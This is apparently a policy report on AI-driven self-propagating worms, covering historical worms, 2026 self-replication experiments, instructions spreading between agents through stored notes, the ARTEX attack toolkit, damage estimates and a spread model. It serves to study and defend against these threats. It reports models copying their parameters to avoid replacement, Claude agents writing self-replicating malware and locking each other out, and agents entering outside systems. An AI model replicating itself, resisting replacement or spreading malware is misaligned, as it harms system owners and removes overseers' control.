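# Cybersecurity policy options for the United States against AI-driven self-propagating threats

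## What are AI-driven self-propagating threats?

AI-driven self-propagating threats are malicious programs or instructions that spread from one computer system to another with the help of artificial intelligence. They build on the computer worm, a program that copies itself between computers without a person acting at each step. Worms are older than the web, and a few have shaped how the United States defends its networks. People can use AI to write a worm, or the worm itself can use an AI model to find a way into each new machine. Researchers led from the University of Toronto demonstrated the second kind in a sealed test network in 2026.

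A worm often gets in through a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that weakens its security. An exploit is code or a technique that uses such a flaw to gain access or control. The payload is the part of the worm that then does the damage, for instance by encrypting a hospital's files. A patch is a software update that fixes the flaw. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report from the research organisation GovAI, describes two delays before a patch protects anyone: the vendor has to write it once the flaw is known, and then users have to install it. A zero-day is a flaw the vendor does not yet know about, so it has no patch. Some weaknesses, such as a factory-set password that nobody changed, never get a patch because nothing in the code is broken.

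The AI programs in these threats are language models, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that are fixed by training. Users of a typical commercial model send requests to the developer's servers, so the developer can watch the traffic, refuse requests and close accounts. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it outside the developer's control. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model reads the state of a task and picks an action, ordinary software carries out the action, and the result goes back to the model. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) studied agents that also keep files of notes between sessions, start work on a schedule and post in group chats.

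### Four threats under one name

People use the label "AI worm" for four different things. The differences matter for policy because a government can order a shutdown only if someone is able to carry it out.

| Threat | Who controls it | What it needs in order to run | Central point that could shut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted worm | Its author, until release; afterwards only through a channel the author built in | Machines with the weaknesses its author chose | None on the AI side; sometimes a command address or kill switch |
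| AI worm with its model on infected machines | Its author sets the goal; the model picks the steps | Weak machines, some of them with a chip that can run the model | None |
| AI worm that calls a remote model | As above | Weak machines and a working connection to the model | Whoever hosts the model |
| Instructions passing between AI agents | Whoever wrote the text, with little hold on it afterwards | Agents that read outside text, store it and send messages | None for the whole; a model vendor or chat service can cut off the agents it serves |
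| AI system copying itself on its own initiative | Possibly nobody | Its own code and parameters, and computers able to run them | The developer or cloud host, while it runs on their machines |

An AI-assisted worm is an ordinary worm, with fixed code, that people built with the help of AI. Because the AI is used only before the worm is released, a developer's refusals and account bans can matter only while someone is writing it. Halstead and Righetti, who focus on this case, argue that less skilled attackers can't launch a large worm today mainly because "elite exploits" are so difficult to write. They define an elite exploit as one that requires no action from the victim, runs the attacker's code remotely with at least administrator rights, and works on more than 10 million systems. If AI made such exploits easy to write, many more people could release something like the worms of 2017.

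As it spreads, an AI worm uses an AI model to choose or adapt how it breaks into each new machine. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes the Toronto prototype, which ran a small open-weight model on a single graphics processor. Infected machines with a suitable chip hosted the model, and weaker devices sent their queries to those hosts. Cleaning one host therefore left the others working, and the worm had no vendor account that could be cancelled.

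A worm that called a commercial model over the internet would be easier to stop, because the vendor could spot the traffic and revoke access. But a worm could combine the two designs. Guan and colleagues note that a future worm could collect access keys for commercial models from the machines it infects, and the vendor would then have to revoke paying customers' keys to block its access.

Instructions that spread between AI agents work differently. An attacker places text where an agent will read it, such as a chat channel or a shared document. The agent saves the text, or a summary of it, in its notes or task list. Later, a scheduled run loads those notes back into the model. The model treats the attacker's words as part of its job and posts a message that other agents read, which restarts the cycle. Zha and Wang assume an attacker who cannot access the agents' files or exploit conventional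 software flaws. Every step stays within permissions the agents already have, so a search for software flaws would miss the attack. Their proposed defence tracks text from untrusted sources and limits what an agent may do after reading it. Guan and colleagues sensibly distinguish these attacks, which mostly use AI applications as a route, from AI worms, in which the model carries out the attack.

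The remaining case is an AI system that copies itself unprompted. Researchers have tested the component skills, including obtaining computing power, copying code or parameters, starting a new instance and keeping access to it. Guan and colleagues judge that these studies establish an emerging capability but do not cover breaking into a varied network of other people's machines. The studies also measure ability, which is weak evidence of what a system would do unprompted. The Toronto worm does not show that a system would replicate unprompted either, because its makers built it to replicate and gave it special tools to do so.

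### Four earlier worms and the responses they drew

On 2 November 1988, a worm spread across the early internet, then a research network of about 60,000 computers. It got in by exploiting two software flaws, guessing passwords, and using settings that let one machine connect to another without a password. Congress's audit office, GAO (1989), reported an estimate of up to 6,000 infections but treated it with caution. That figure was extrapolated from an estimate that a tenth of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were infected. A Harvard researcher who questioned users estimated the total at 1,000 to 3,000.

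Programmers at Berkeley published fixes within two days, but distributing them was harder. Users did not know whom to tell, and many sites had disconnected to protect themselves, which also cut them off from news of the fixes. Almost a month later, some had still not reconnected. In mid-November, the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, set up the first Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University, with five coordinators and more than 100 specialists on call. The team could recommend action but, GAO noted, had no authority to order it. The courts sentenced the worm's author, Robert Morris, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. According to the security company Bitdefender, he received three years' probation, community service and a fine.

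The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008, about four weeks after Microsoft patched the Windows flaw it used. In January 2009, one security firm estimated that 30 per cent of Windows machines still lacked the patch. The worm gathered millions of computers into a botnet, a network of hijacked machines under remote control. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study commissioned by the Department of Homeland Security, describes the weak point in early versions of the worm. They checked 250 new web addresses a day for instructions, so whoever registered those addresses first could control whether any instructions arrived.

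Microsoft, antivirus firms, academics and ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names, organised to secure the addresses Conficker generated before the worm's author could use them. Route Fifty (2011) counted more than 30 organisations in the resulting Conficker Working Group, including the FBI and Homeland Security, though the group had no official sponsor. The worm's author then released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day. The group had less than three weeks to arrange blocking with more than 100 countries, and mostly succeeded. Its members believed they had kept the author from taking control of the botnet but had failed to clean up the infected machines, millions of which remained. The Rendon Group also recommended an official channel for alerting the US government, because the experts had been relying on personal contacts.

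The 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya spread widely because they used exploits that the National Security Agency had developed. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked the exploits in April, and attackers had used them in both worms within two months. WannaCry struck on 12 May, encrypting files and demanding ransom on more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. England's health service suffered badly, and the National Audit Office found in its *Investigation* (2017) that every infected organisation there had been running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. In March and April, the service's digital agency had warned organisations to patch, but it had no power to make hospitals comply, and the health department had no formal way of checking whether they had.

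A British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, stopped the WannaCry attack by luck. The worm's code contacted an unregistered web address, and when Hutchins registered it that evening, the worm stopped locking machines. Halstead and Righetti call this an accidental kill switch and say it halted the attack seven hours after it started.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles and argued that intelligence agencies should disclose flaws instead of hoarding them. In November 2017 the White House published its rules for deciding whether agencies tell a vendor about a flaw or keep it secret. Inside Privacy attributes the release partly to criticism over such attacks. The Washington Times (2017) reported that the rules require agencies to revisit any decision to withhold a flaw a year after making it.

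NotPetya followed on 27 June, first hitting Ukraine and then reaching companies such as Merck and FedEx. Microsoft (2017) found that it used login details stolen from infected machines as well as the leaked exploits, so a fully patched computer could still be infected if it shared a network with an unpatched one. The White House responded diplomatically in February 2018, blaming Russia and promising "international consequences", CNN (2018) reported.

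### Why one patch may not stop an adaptive worm

Every copy of a fixed worm carries the same attacks. When a vendor patches the flaw that the worm depends on, each machine that installs the patch is protected from all the copies, and the worm gradually runs out of targets. Guan and colleagues say that patching a finite set of flaws has been enough to interrupt every worm so far. This slightly overstates the role of patching, which doesn't stop a worm from using stolen logins, as NotPetya did, or guessing passwords, as the 1988 worm did. But those worms also had a finite list of methods, which defenders could work out by taking apart a captured copy. Conficker changed in response to its opponents only when its author released new versions, weeks or months apart.

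An AI worm can make that kind of change at each machine. Its model examines the target, identifies likely weaknesses, writes an attack to match, and tries something else if the attack fails. Defenders who capture a copy therefore learn much less about how the worm will attack the next machine. Patching one flaw closes one path but may leave others open, including carelessly chosen passwords and settings that no patch can fix.

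New patches can help attackers for a while. GAO observed in 1989 that publicising a fix also reveals the flaw, so intruders try to exploit it before maintainers install the fix. The Toronto prototype automatically used public advisories to exploit flaws disclosed after its model's training ended.

The experiment established that a worm need not depend on one flaw, but it did not test how such a worm would fare in a well-maintained network. The researchers gave every machine at least one exploitable weakness and installed no antivirus software or active firewalls. An adaptive worm, like a fixed one, cannot infect a machine with no usable weakness. The prototype also spread far more slowly than its predecessors, because each target took hundreds of calls to the model. Patching would still help against this kind of worm, but defenders would have to keep up with many weaknesses on many machines,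 whereas in 2017 they could tell everyone to install one update.

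## What have experiments and real incidents shown so far?

Researchers have built AI worms that spread through sealed test networks, and criminals have used AI agents to break into real organisations. The attacks that US agencies described in late 2026 were fast and numerous, but people chose the targets, and the agencies did not report malware that copied itself from victim to victim. Four studies from 2026 tested how much of a worm's work AI can do.

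### The Toronto worm over seven days

Guan and colleagues ran their prototype worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines. The network mixed Linux servers, Windows computers and smaller internet-connected devices, with weaknesses that are common in company networks. No person steered the worm during a run. On average, it found 31.3 weaknesses, gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them. The paper reports that the worm broke into 73.8 per cent of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 machines is 70 per cent. The higher figure seems to come from dividing 23.1 by the 31.3 weaknesses.

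The copies made further copies. The worm reached 5.1 generations on average and seven at most, where the first generation is the machines infected directly from the starting computer. That is a demanding test for a small model, because a worm that produced slightly broken copies would die out early. The worm spread from one machine to about 21 in a week, doubling roughly every day and a half, but the network was too small to show whether that pace could last.

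The worm exploited three newly disclosed flaws, all from 2026. This is evidence that a small model can turn a public advisory into a working attack within days. Guan and colleagues go further and conclude that a worm like this could outpace many organisations' patching, but three flaws are too few to show how often such attacks would succeed elsewhere.

Earlier tests had found small models too unreliable for such work. The models wrote faulty code, repeated attacks that had already failed and lost track of what they had learned. Guan and colleagues argue that the models mainly lacked technical information, not the ability to reason. They supplied that information through a harness, software that feeds a model information and carries out its actions. If they are right, testing a small model on its own can badly understate what it could do with a good harness. It would also mean that the worm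 depended on expert work that doesn't come with a downloaded model. The researchers have withheld the details of that work.

### Replication success within a year

A month earlier, Palisade Research had published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), which compared ten models on a shorter task. An agent on one machine was told to break into a second, copy a model and its harness there, and start the copy. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The success rates exclude runs in which the model refused. Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes the GPT models, and the Chinese company Alibaba makes the open-weight Qwen models.

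| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
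| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

The success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6 to 81 per cent between releases nine months apart. The Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves because their parameters stay on the developers' servers, so the researchers had them install the largest Qwen model instead. The 81 per cent therefore measures skill at breaking in and setting up software, and Anthropic could still have cut off the Claude model directing the attack. The Qwen models did copy themselves. The version with 27 billion parameters succeeded in a third of the runs it did not refuse, using a single data-centre chip.

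Counting refusals as failures cuts the success rates of some models by more than half, from 19 to 7 per cent for the largest Qwen model and from 33 to 15 per cent for GPT-5.4. Refusals would do little to hinder an attacker who can try again, at least with an open-weight model, where no company is monitoring the attempts.

Breaking in was often easier than producing a working copy of the model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B took full control of the target in 81 per cent of its runs but produced a working copy in only 13 per cent. Its failures were mostly in finding, moving and starting a large model on an unfamiliar machine. A developer could train a model to refuse to hack, but could hardly train it to be bad at these tasks, because they are ordinary system administration, which AI developers want their products to do well.

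Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could repeat the process. With the largest Qwen model, the success rate was 9 per cent for the second machine in a chain and 6 per cent for the third. In a separate demonstration, they rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on one of them. It spread to the other three in turn in 2 hours and 41 minutes, exploiting a different kind of flaw each time. The researchers then ended the test.

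This was an AI worm in the full sense, since each copy ran its own model and chose how to break into the next machine. But the test was easy because each target had one simple flaw and no defences, and each copy started with the location of its next target instead of having to find it.

### Spreading to cheap home devices

Both of those worms needed at least one machine with a powerful chip, which limits the range of useful targets. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026), both researchers at Anthropic, studied whether a worm could work without such a chip. Their study combines several separate experiments that news coverage tended to treat as one.

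In one experiment, researchers split an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android television boxes. Each box cost about $55 and had too little memory to hold the model alone, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or a thousand tokens in about 43 minutes. The researchers bought, connected and configured the boxes themselves, so the experiment shows that a model can run on such devices but not how it would spread to them.

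The test of spreading used eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. Of the open-weight models tested, only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials. In the fifth, it reached seven, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *Claude团队又搞事* (2026).

Two features of the set-up weaken this result. *Anthropic測AI跨裝置複製，電視盒與雲端實驗各做到哪一步？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, explains that GLM-5.2 stayed on an outside server throughout and installed a much smaller model on the devices. The researchers' software also started the next agent when a new copy passed a check. Switching off the outside server would have stopped the spread, although the study's title suggests this would not be possible.

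The researchers had also removed the login step, so the devices accepted commands from anyone on the network. Zhou and Freeman call the results an upper bound for that reason. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes them as acknowledging that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". However, 林 cites an August 2026 analysis by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, which found that some television boxes leave the factory with the same access open. The operators of an existing botnet called Kimwolf had been using that access to install their software.

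量子位 reports that Kimwolf infected more than two million devices at its peak. In groups of fifteen, that many devices could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model, with the combined output of roughly 40 high-end data-centre chips. That is modest computing power, but it would be valuable to an attacker because the devices are spread across many homes and no single owner could turn them all off.

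### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman expect that, if small models keep improving at their historical rate, those with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026, and that self-sufficient worms built on small models "may be possible soon after". The small models they tested could already do many of the steps separately. One with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Copies also did better when earlier copies had left them notes. Nolan reports that success at the set-up task rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones.

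In early December the forecast period had a few weeks left. The forecast already looks cautious in one respect, because the Palisade chain of May used a 27-billion-parameter model and the Toronto worm also ran on a small model. Small models can evidently complete the whole cycle with a good harness and a suitable chip.

Cheap hardware would slow a worm that carried its own model. If a worm on television boxes needed 200 model calls per target, in line with the Toronto worm's hundreds, and each call ran to a thousand tokens, generating the text alone would take almost six days for each target. That fits Zhou and Freeman's estimate that the number of infected devices would double in days, not minutes. If it doubled every three days, a worm that started on one device would need about two months to reach a million. WannaCry spread far faster, but it had an accidental kill switch, and a worm that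 carried its own model would not need one.

### Agents that wrote self-replicating code unasked

In all three of these studies, people had told the AI to spread. Air and colleagues cite two studies of what models do unprompted. In one from 2025, more than half of the tested models tried to copy themselves when their work came under pressure and they had access to a suitable computer cluster. In the other, from 2024, some models tried to copy their parameters to another server after learning that they would be replaced.

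Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a case in which researchers asked three agents, all running the same Claude model, to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. Only one version could end up in use, and the agents were not told about one another. According to Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026), they began fighting within four hours of noticing one another because each had concluded that the others were deliberately sabotaging its work.

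In an Anthropic experiment, Claude agents shut down each other's programs and locked each other out of accounts. *Anthropic Claude Agents Wage Malware 'Turf War'* (Ticong, 2026) reports that some also released self-replicating malware. The Chinese outlet 新智元 gives the most detailed account in *三个Claude互相封号、投毒、栽赃！* (2026). Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model it tested. With Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, in which the agents removed their malicious code, apologised and asked a human to step in. This figure does not measure how often the conflicts produced malware.

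新智元 describes these programs coming back after a rival deleted them, on a machine where the agents already had administrator rights. It does not describe them breaking into new machines, so they were not worms. The experiment still matters for policy because an agent with an ordinary assignment and too much access wrote malware to protect its work, although no one involved wanted malware. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during tests that a configuration mistake had connected to the internet. A law aimed only at people who intend to release a worm would miss cases like these.

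### Attacks outside the laboratory

In the best-documented real cases, the attackers have been people using new tools. At the end of November 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect the government's civilian networks and the country's critical infrastructure, warned about agentic offensive frameworks. The US government uses this term for toolkits in which AI agents automate stages of a cyberattack. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) lists five. The agency had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal civilian agencies, at state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and at critical infrastructure organisations, but it did not say how many.

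The best known of these toolkits is ARTEX. A developer published it in July 2026 for penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. By August criminals were using it. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert of 13 November, outlines how it works. A person states a goal in ordinary language, and AI agents turn it into commands and run them. Some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Attackers with little expertise could run several intrusions at once.

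The FBI attributes a series of thefts from South Korean financial institutions to ARTEX. The thefts exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. CISA also points defenders to a Microsoft report of 6 November on criminals using ARTEX against the financial sector. In another case, attackers compromised customers of a cloud backup service and through them gained access to more than 2,250 other organisations' accounts. A fairly successful worm might reach that many, but these attackers did it without self-copying because so many organisations had trusted the same supplier.

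Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* that the developer withdrew the code on 8 October and denied responsibility for the crimes. By then there were copies, modified versions and a commercial edition. A news brief, ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), reports that a scan of the public internet from June to late November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, 7,596 of which first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belong to researchers and authorised testers, so the total is not a count of attackers, but it suggests that withdrawing the original achieved very little.

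People pick ARTEX's targets and supervise its attacks, according to ThreatRoundup, which cites a further FBI notice of 5 December. Neither the FBI nor CISA describes infected machines infecting others by themselves, so ARTEX is not a worm. It has no AI model of its own, so users connect it to an outside one, most often a low-cost model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The FBI notes that this model shows no visible resistance when the user presents the work as penetration testing. There is therefore usually a company that could refuse the requests, even if it currently does not.

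Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), dated 30 October, described the same pattern a month before CISA and offered guidance against "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers with such toolkits. CyberInsider reports that Google also found a criminal who used a group of AI agents to build and launch, in less than six hours, a large operation to steal login details. The agents saved the criminal preparation time, but nothing in the account indicates that the operation was a worm.

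A program called PROMPTSPY comes closer to being an AI worm. Google Cloud describes it as malware that uses an AI model while it runs to interpret the state of the infected machine and generate suitable commands. An AI worm would need the same ability to adapt, but it would also have to copy itself to new machines. Google's description does not mention self-copying, so PROMPTSPY counts as AI-enabled malware rather than an AI worm.

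### How near is the threat?

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system project and runs the software company CIQ, rejected Anthropic's October study outright. He objected, Nolan reports, that the researchers launched the AI programs with their own software, instructed them to spread, and targeted machines that required no password. Kurtzer wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still "failed to demonstrate the headline."

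He is right about the headline, since the controlling model never left its server. His complaint applies less to the Toronto and Palisade worms, which had to break into their targets and ran on models they had copied there. His criticism that the test networks were weak still applies to them. None of this evidence shows an AI worm getting through a competently defended network.

The researchers mostly concede this. Guan and colleagues wanted to know whether an adaptive worm was possible at all, and they deliberately left out features that would have made theirs harder to detect. Zhou and Freeman present their result as an upper bound. The researchers' stronger reply is that weak machines are plentiful, as Kimwolf's two million devices show, and that a worm does not need the well-defended ones.

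A worm with a low success rate can still grow if each copy makes, on average, more than one further copy before someone removes it. At the 6 per cent success rate Palisade reported for the third machine in a chain, a copy would need about 17 attempts to replace itself, and 50 attempts would produce three new copies on average. The number of attempts a copy gets depends on how quickly defenders notice it, which can't be measured on test networks without defenders.

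Defenders might notice an AI-driven worm quickly because AI models are large. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up more than 13 gigabytes, and copying that much data to every new victim would stand out in the records of a well-run network. The designs tested so far partly avoid this. The Toronto worm put its model only on machines with a suitable chip, and some of Palisade's agents chose on their own to download the model from Hugging Face, a public hosting site. Each approach leaves other traces, such as a stream of queries to an infected machine or downloads that the hosting site can log. Companies that monitor their networks are much more likely to notice these signs than someone with an infected television box at home.

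The FBI says that ARTEX's traffic on real networks is noisy and may set off alarms, and that security software on victims' machines blocked some attempts to move further in. It also warns that an attack can be over before defenders have coordinated a response. CISA insists that the toolkits use the same techniques and exploit the same weaknesses as earlier attacks, so it advises familiar measures, such as prompt patching and dividing up networks. Guan and colleagues recommend some of the same measures. The two camps therefore disagree less about which defences work than about whether enough organisations will have them in place. WannaCry spread in 2017 even though a patch had been available for two months, which supports those who doubt that enough will.

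The strongest argument for urgency is the pace of improvement. Casanova-Mazet, an outside expert interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, said, "What is genuinely new is the trajectory", and pointed to the rise from 6 to 81 per cent. Most of that rise came between two Claude releases three months apart, while OpenAI's models stayed at zero for two releases and then jumped to 33 per cent. Progress that comes in jumps makes any forecast to the month unreliable, including Anthropic's, and the forecasts could be too early or too late. The rise also took place on easy targets. On this evidence, an AI worm among neglected home devices is plausible within a year or so, because the devices already have weaknesses it could exploit and few owners are watching. The experiments give much less reason to expect one soon in a patched and monitored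 company network.

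## How much damage could an AI worm do, and where can policy reduce it?

Few researchers have estimated the cost of worms built with AI. The most detailed attempt, the GovAI report by Halstead and Righetti, covers AI-assisted worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data, but not worms that change after release. Its figures still show roughly what a large worm costs and which assumptions most affect the risk. For a worm that adapts, a simple calculation comparing how fast it spreads with how fast defenders remove it gives a rough guide.

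### Who could release a worm, and who would

The GovAI model multiplies three quantities. Capability is the probability that a given type of attacker could build a data-damaging worm within a year. Willingness is the probability that at least one attacker of that type would release a worm if able to. Damage is the economic cost of the attack. For each of five types of attacker, capability times willingness gives a yearly probability p, and the chance that at least one type attacks is:

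P(attack) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

Multiplying the probability of at least one major worm in a year by the damage it would do gives the expected cost of the year's first major worm. Halstead and Righetti count only the first worm because it could frighten people into better security or inspire imitators, and they saw no good way to model which. For their median estimates, before any further progress in AI, they split capability into building an elite exploit and doing the rest of the work.

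| Type of attacker | Approximate number | Could build an elite exploit | Could do the rest | At least one willing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 1 million | 0% | 1% | 99% |
| Individual professional hacker | 10,000–100,000 | 0.1% | 8% | 85% |
| Experienced team of ten | 100–1,000 | 6% | 33% | 4% |
| State with about 100 hackers (North Korea, Iran) | 10–50 | 33% | 100% | 4% |
| Leading cyber power (US, China, Russia) | About 5 | 95% | 100% | 3% |

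The attackers most likely to release a worm if they had one are the least able to build it. Taken at face value, these medians imply about a 4 per cent chance of a major worm each year, with nearly all of that risk coming from states. The historical record suggests a higher chance, about 13 per cent, but that figure is based on only two worms since 2009, both of which used the same leaked exploits.

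AI could upset this pattern by giving skills to the people with the least restraint. In the report's main scenario, AI lets a quarter of individual professional hackers build elite exploits with three months of full-time work. This raises the model's estimate of expected damage by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

The risk depends heavily on whether AI would help with the rest of the work of building a worm, as well as with exploits. If it helped only with exploits, the table's figures would give individual professionals a yearly chance of 25% × 8% × 85%, or 1.7%. Some evidence suggests that the rest is hard. In 2017 anyone could download the leaked exploits, but states turned them into the two big worms, and North Korea's WannaCry code was full of errors. Halstead and Righetti expect that a model able to write elite exploits would probably be good at the remaining tasks too, since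 both draw on general coding ability. The 2026 replication experiments, in which models handled the whole sequence on easy targets, support this view.

The model may also understate the risk from individuals, because it treats all attackers of one type as equally skilled. Skill varies, and the most skilled 2 per cent of 10,000 hackers would be 200 people. According to a footnote, the model might, in retrospect, have included the number of attackers separately.

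The largest disagreement is over how willing criminal teams would be to use a worm. Halstead and Righetti put their willingness at 4 per cent, while the median expert they surveyed said 60 per cent and the median forecaster 90. Halstead and Righetti reason that a worm attracts too much attention to be profitable. The gang behind Conficker never used its botnet for a major attack because the worm had become so conspicuous. Russia, which rarely prosecutes such hackers, arrested members of the group behind the Colonial Pipeline attack after it caused a diplomatic incident. If they are right, the threat of arrest already restrains organised crime, but not the lone hackers whom AI would help most.

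### From $1 billion to $150 billion

Halstead and Righetti found only one academic estimate of NotPetya's damage that explains its method. Crosignani and colleagues (2023) added up $1.8 billion in losses reported by eight companies. They then estimated that those companies' customers lost a further $7.3 billion in profits, based on a comparison with similar firms. The total could be too high, because one firm's lost sales are often a rival's gain, or too low, because it omits Ukraine, where about three-quarters of the infections occurred. A cruder method, scaling up from a Ukrainian minister's claim about lost national income, gives $2.6 billion. The GovAI report estimates the damage at $3 billion to $10 billion and gives more weight to the upper end.

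It estimates that WannaCry cost $1 billion to $4 billion. It extrapolates the lower figure from the costs to English hospitals and reaches the upper one by assuming that each infection cost as much as a NotPetya infection, about $17,000.

Both worms could have done far more harm. WannaCry was doubling about every 1.2 hours before its kill switch stopped it, and about 400 million computers ran versions of Windows that it could have infected if unpatched. Extending that growth for another 13 hours gives damage of $3.9 trillion, which is an overestimate because growth slows as a worm runs out of targets and people disconnect their machines. Costs also level off, since a company that has already shut down with a tenth of its computers infected loses much less when the rest are infected.

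The insurer Lloyd's has modeled similar scenarios, in which a worm encrypts tens of millions of computers and costs the world $85 billion to $193 billion. Halstead and Righetti conclude that a worst-case version of the 2017 worms would have cost around $100 billion. They use $150 billion as a rough ceiling for today, when better security makes such a worm harder to build. Their report gives a floor of $10 billion in one part and $1 billion in another.

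Lloyd's puts the cost of each infected computer at about $2,600, mostly from lost business, so its figures apply poorly to a worm on home devices. At that rate, a million infected office machines would cost $2.6 billion, while replacing a million television boxes at $55 each would cost $55 million. The serious harm would come from what the attacker did with the infected boxes, such as flooding other networks with traffic.

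### What the survey adds

Halstead and Righetti checked their judgement against a pilot survey run with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people, who read a 16-page summary that left out Halstead and Righetti's estimates and received an average of about $700 each. In July and August 2025, 21 people answered: eight cybersecurity experts and 13 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. A second wave in December and January drew 17 answers, only four from experts.

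The first wave estimated the damage in 2026 with and without the jump in hackers' abilities, on the assumption that anyone could download the AI model without safeguards. (The median respondents expected tighter release policies to reduce the risk, but disagreed widely about how much.)

| Forecast for 2026 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm costing $10 billion or more, with the jump | 41% (3.5 times the baseline) | 15% (3 times the baseline) |
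| Expected damage from all such worms, without the jump | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected damage from all such worms, with the jump | $67 billion | $33 billion |

The paper itself describes the $10 billion and $15 billion baselines as implausible, because damage since 2009 has averaged on the order of $1 billion a year. The ratios are more useful than the dollar amounts. Both groups thought that widespread access to elite exploits would multiply the risk several times over, and neither expected it to rise a hundredfold.

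Even the ratios deserve caution, because the experts were people the researchers could easily reach, and some had commented on drafts of the report. Respondents did not discuss their answers with one another. Nobody can check most of the forecasts for accuracy, because they depend on a hypothetical test result. Halstead and Righetti ask readers to treat the numbers as order-of-magnitude estimates.

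The median expert in the survey expected AI to reach the threshold in 2031 or 2032, and the median superforecaster in 2029 or 2030 (the report's summary and main text differ by a year). The report says these dates "now appear conservative" because the survey came before Anthropic's Claude Mythos. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to exploit known flaws in the Firefox browser, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos, previewed in April 2026, produced 181 working exploits for the same flaws.

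None of the Mythos exploits that Anthropic described met all four criteria for an elite exploit. The closest took full control of machines running FreeBSD without any action by the victim, but FreeBSD runs on too few computers to qualify. Expert teams with large budgets ran these tests, whereas the threshold concerns moderately skilled individuals. Still, Halstead and Righetti cannot rule out that an open-weight model as strong as Mythos, without safeguards, would reach the threshold. That evidence makes a forecast of 2029 or later hard to defend.

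### A simple model of spread

Whether a worm costs $1 billion or $100 billion depends largely on how many machines it reaches. Mathematical models of how worms spread date back to at least 2002, when *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver) presented one derived from data on the Code Red worm of July 2001. A simpler model, of the kind epidemiologists use for disease, needs only two rates.

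Suppose each infected machine infects b others a day while most vulnerable machines are still clean. Defenders remove a fraction g of the infections each day, so the average infection lasts 1/g days. Early in the outbreak, the number of infected machines, I, changes at the rate:

dI/dt = (b − g) × I

The number of infections therefore doubles every ln 2/(b − g) days, where ln 2 is about 0.693. Over its lifetime, one infection produces R = b/g new ones. The worm grows if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1.

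This example assumes that infections double every three days and last 30 days on average. The doubling time is in line with Zhou and Freeman's estimate that a worm on home devices would double in days. The growth rate b − g is 0.693/3, or 0.231 a day, and g is 1/30, or 0.033 a day. So b is about 0.26 a day and R is about 7.9.

To push R below 1 by removal alone, defenders would have to cut the average infection from 30 days to less than 1/b, about 3.8 days. With protection alone, they would have to make a share 1 − 1/R of the vulnerable machines immune, about 87 per cent. Either would be very difficult, but their effects multiply, so protecting half the machines and cutting the average infection to a week would bring R down to about 0.925.

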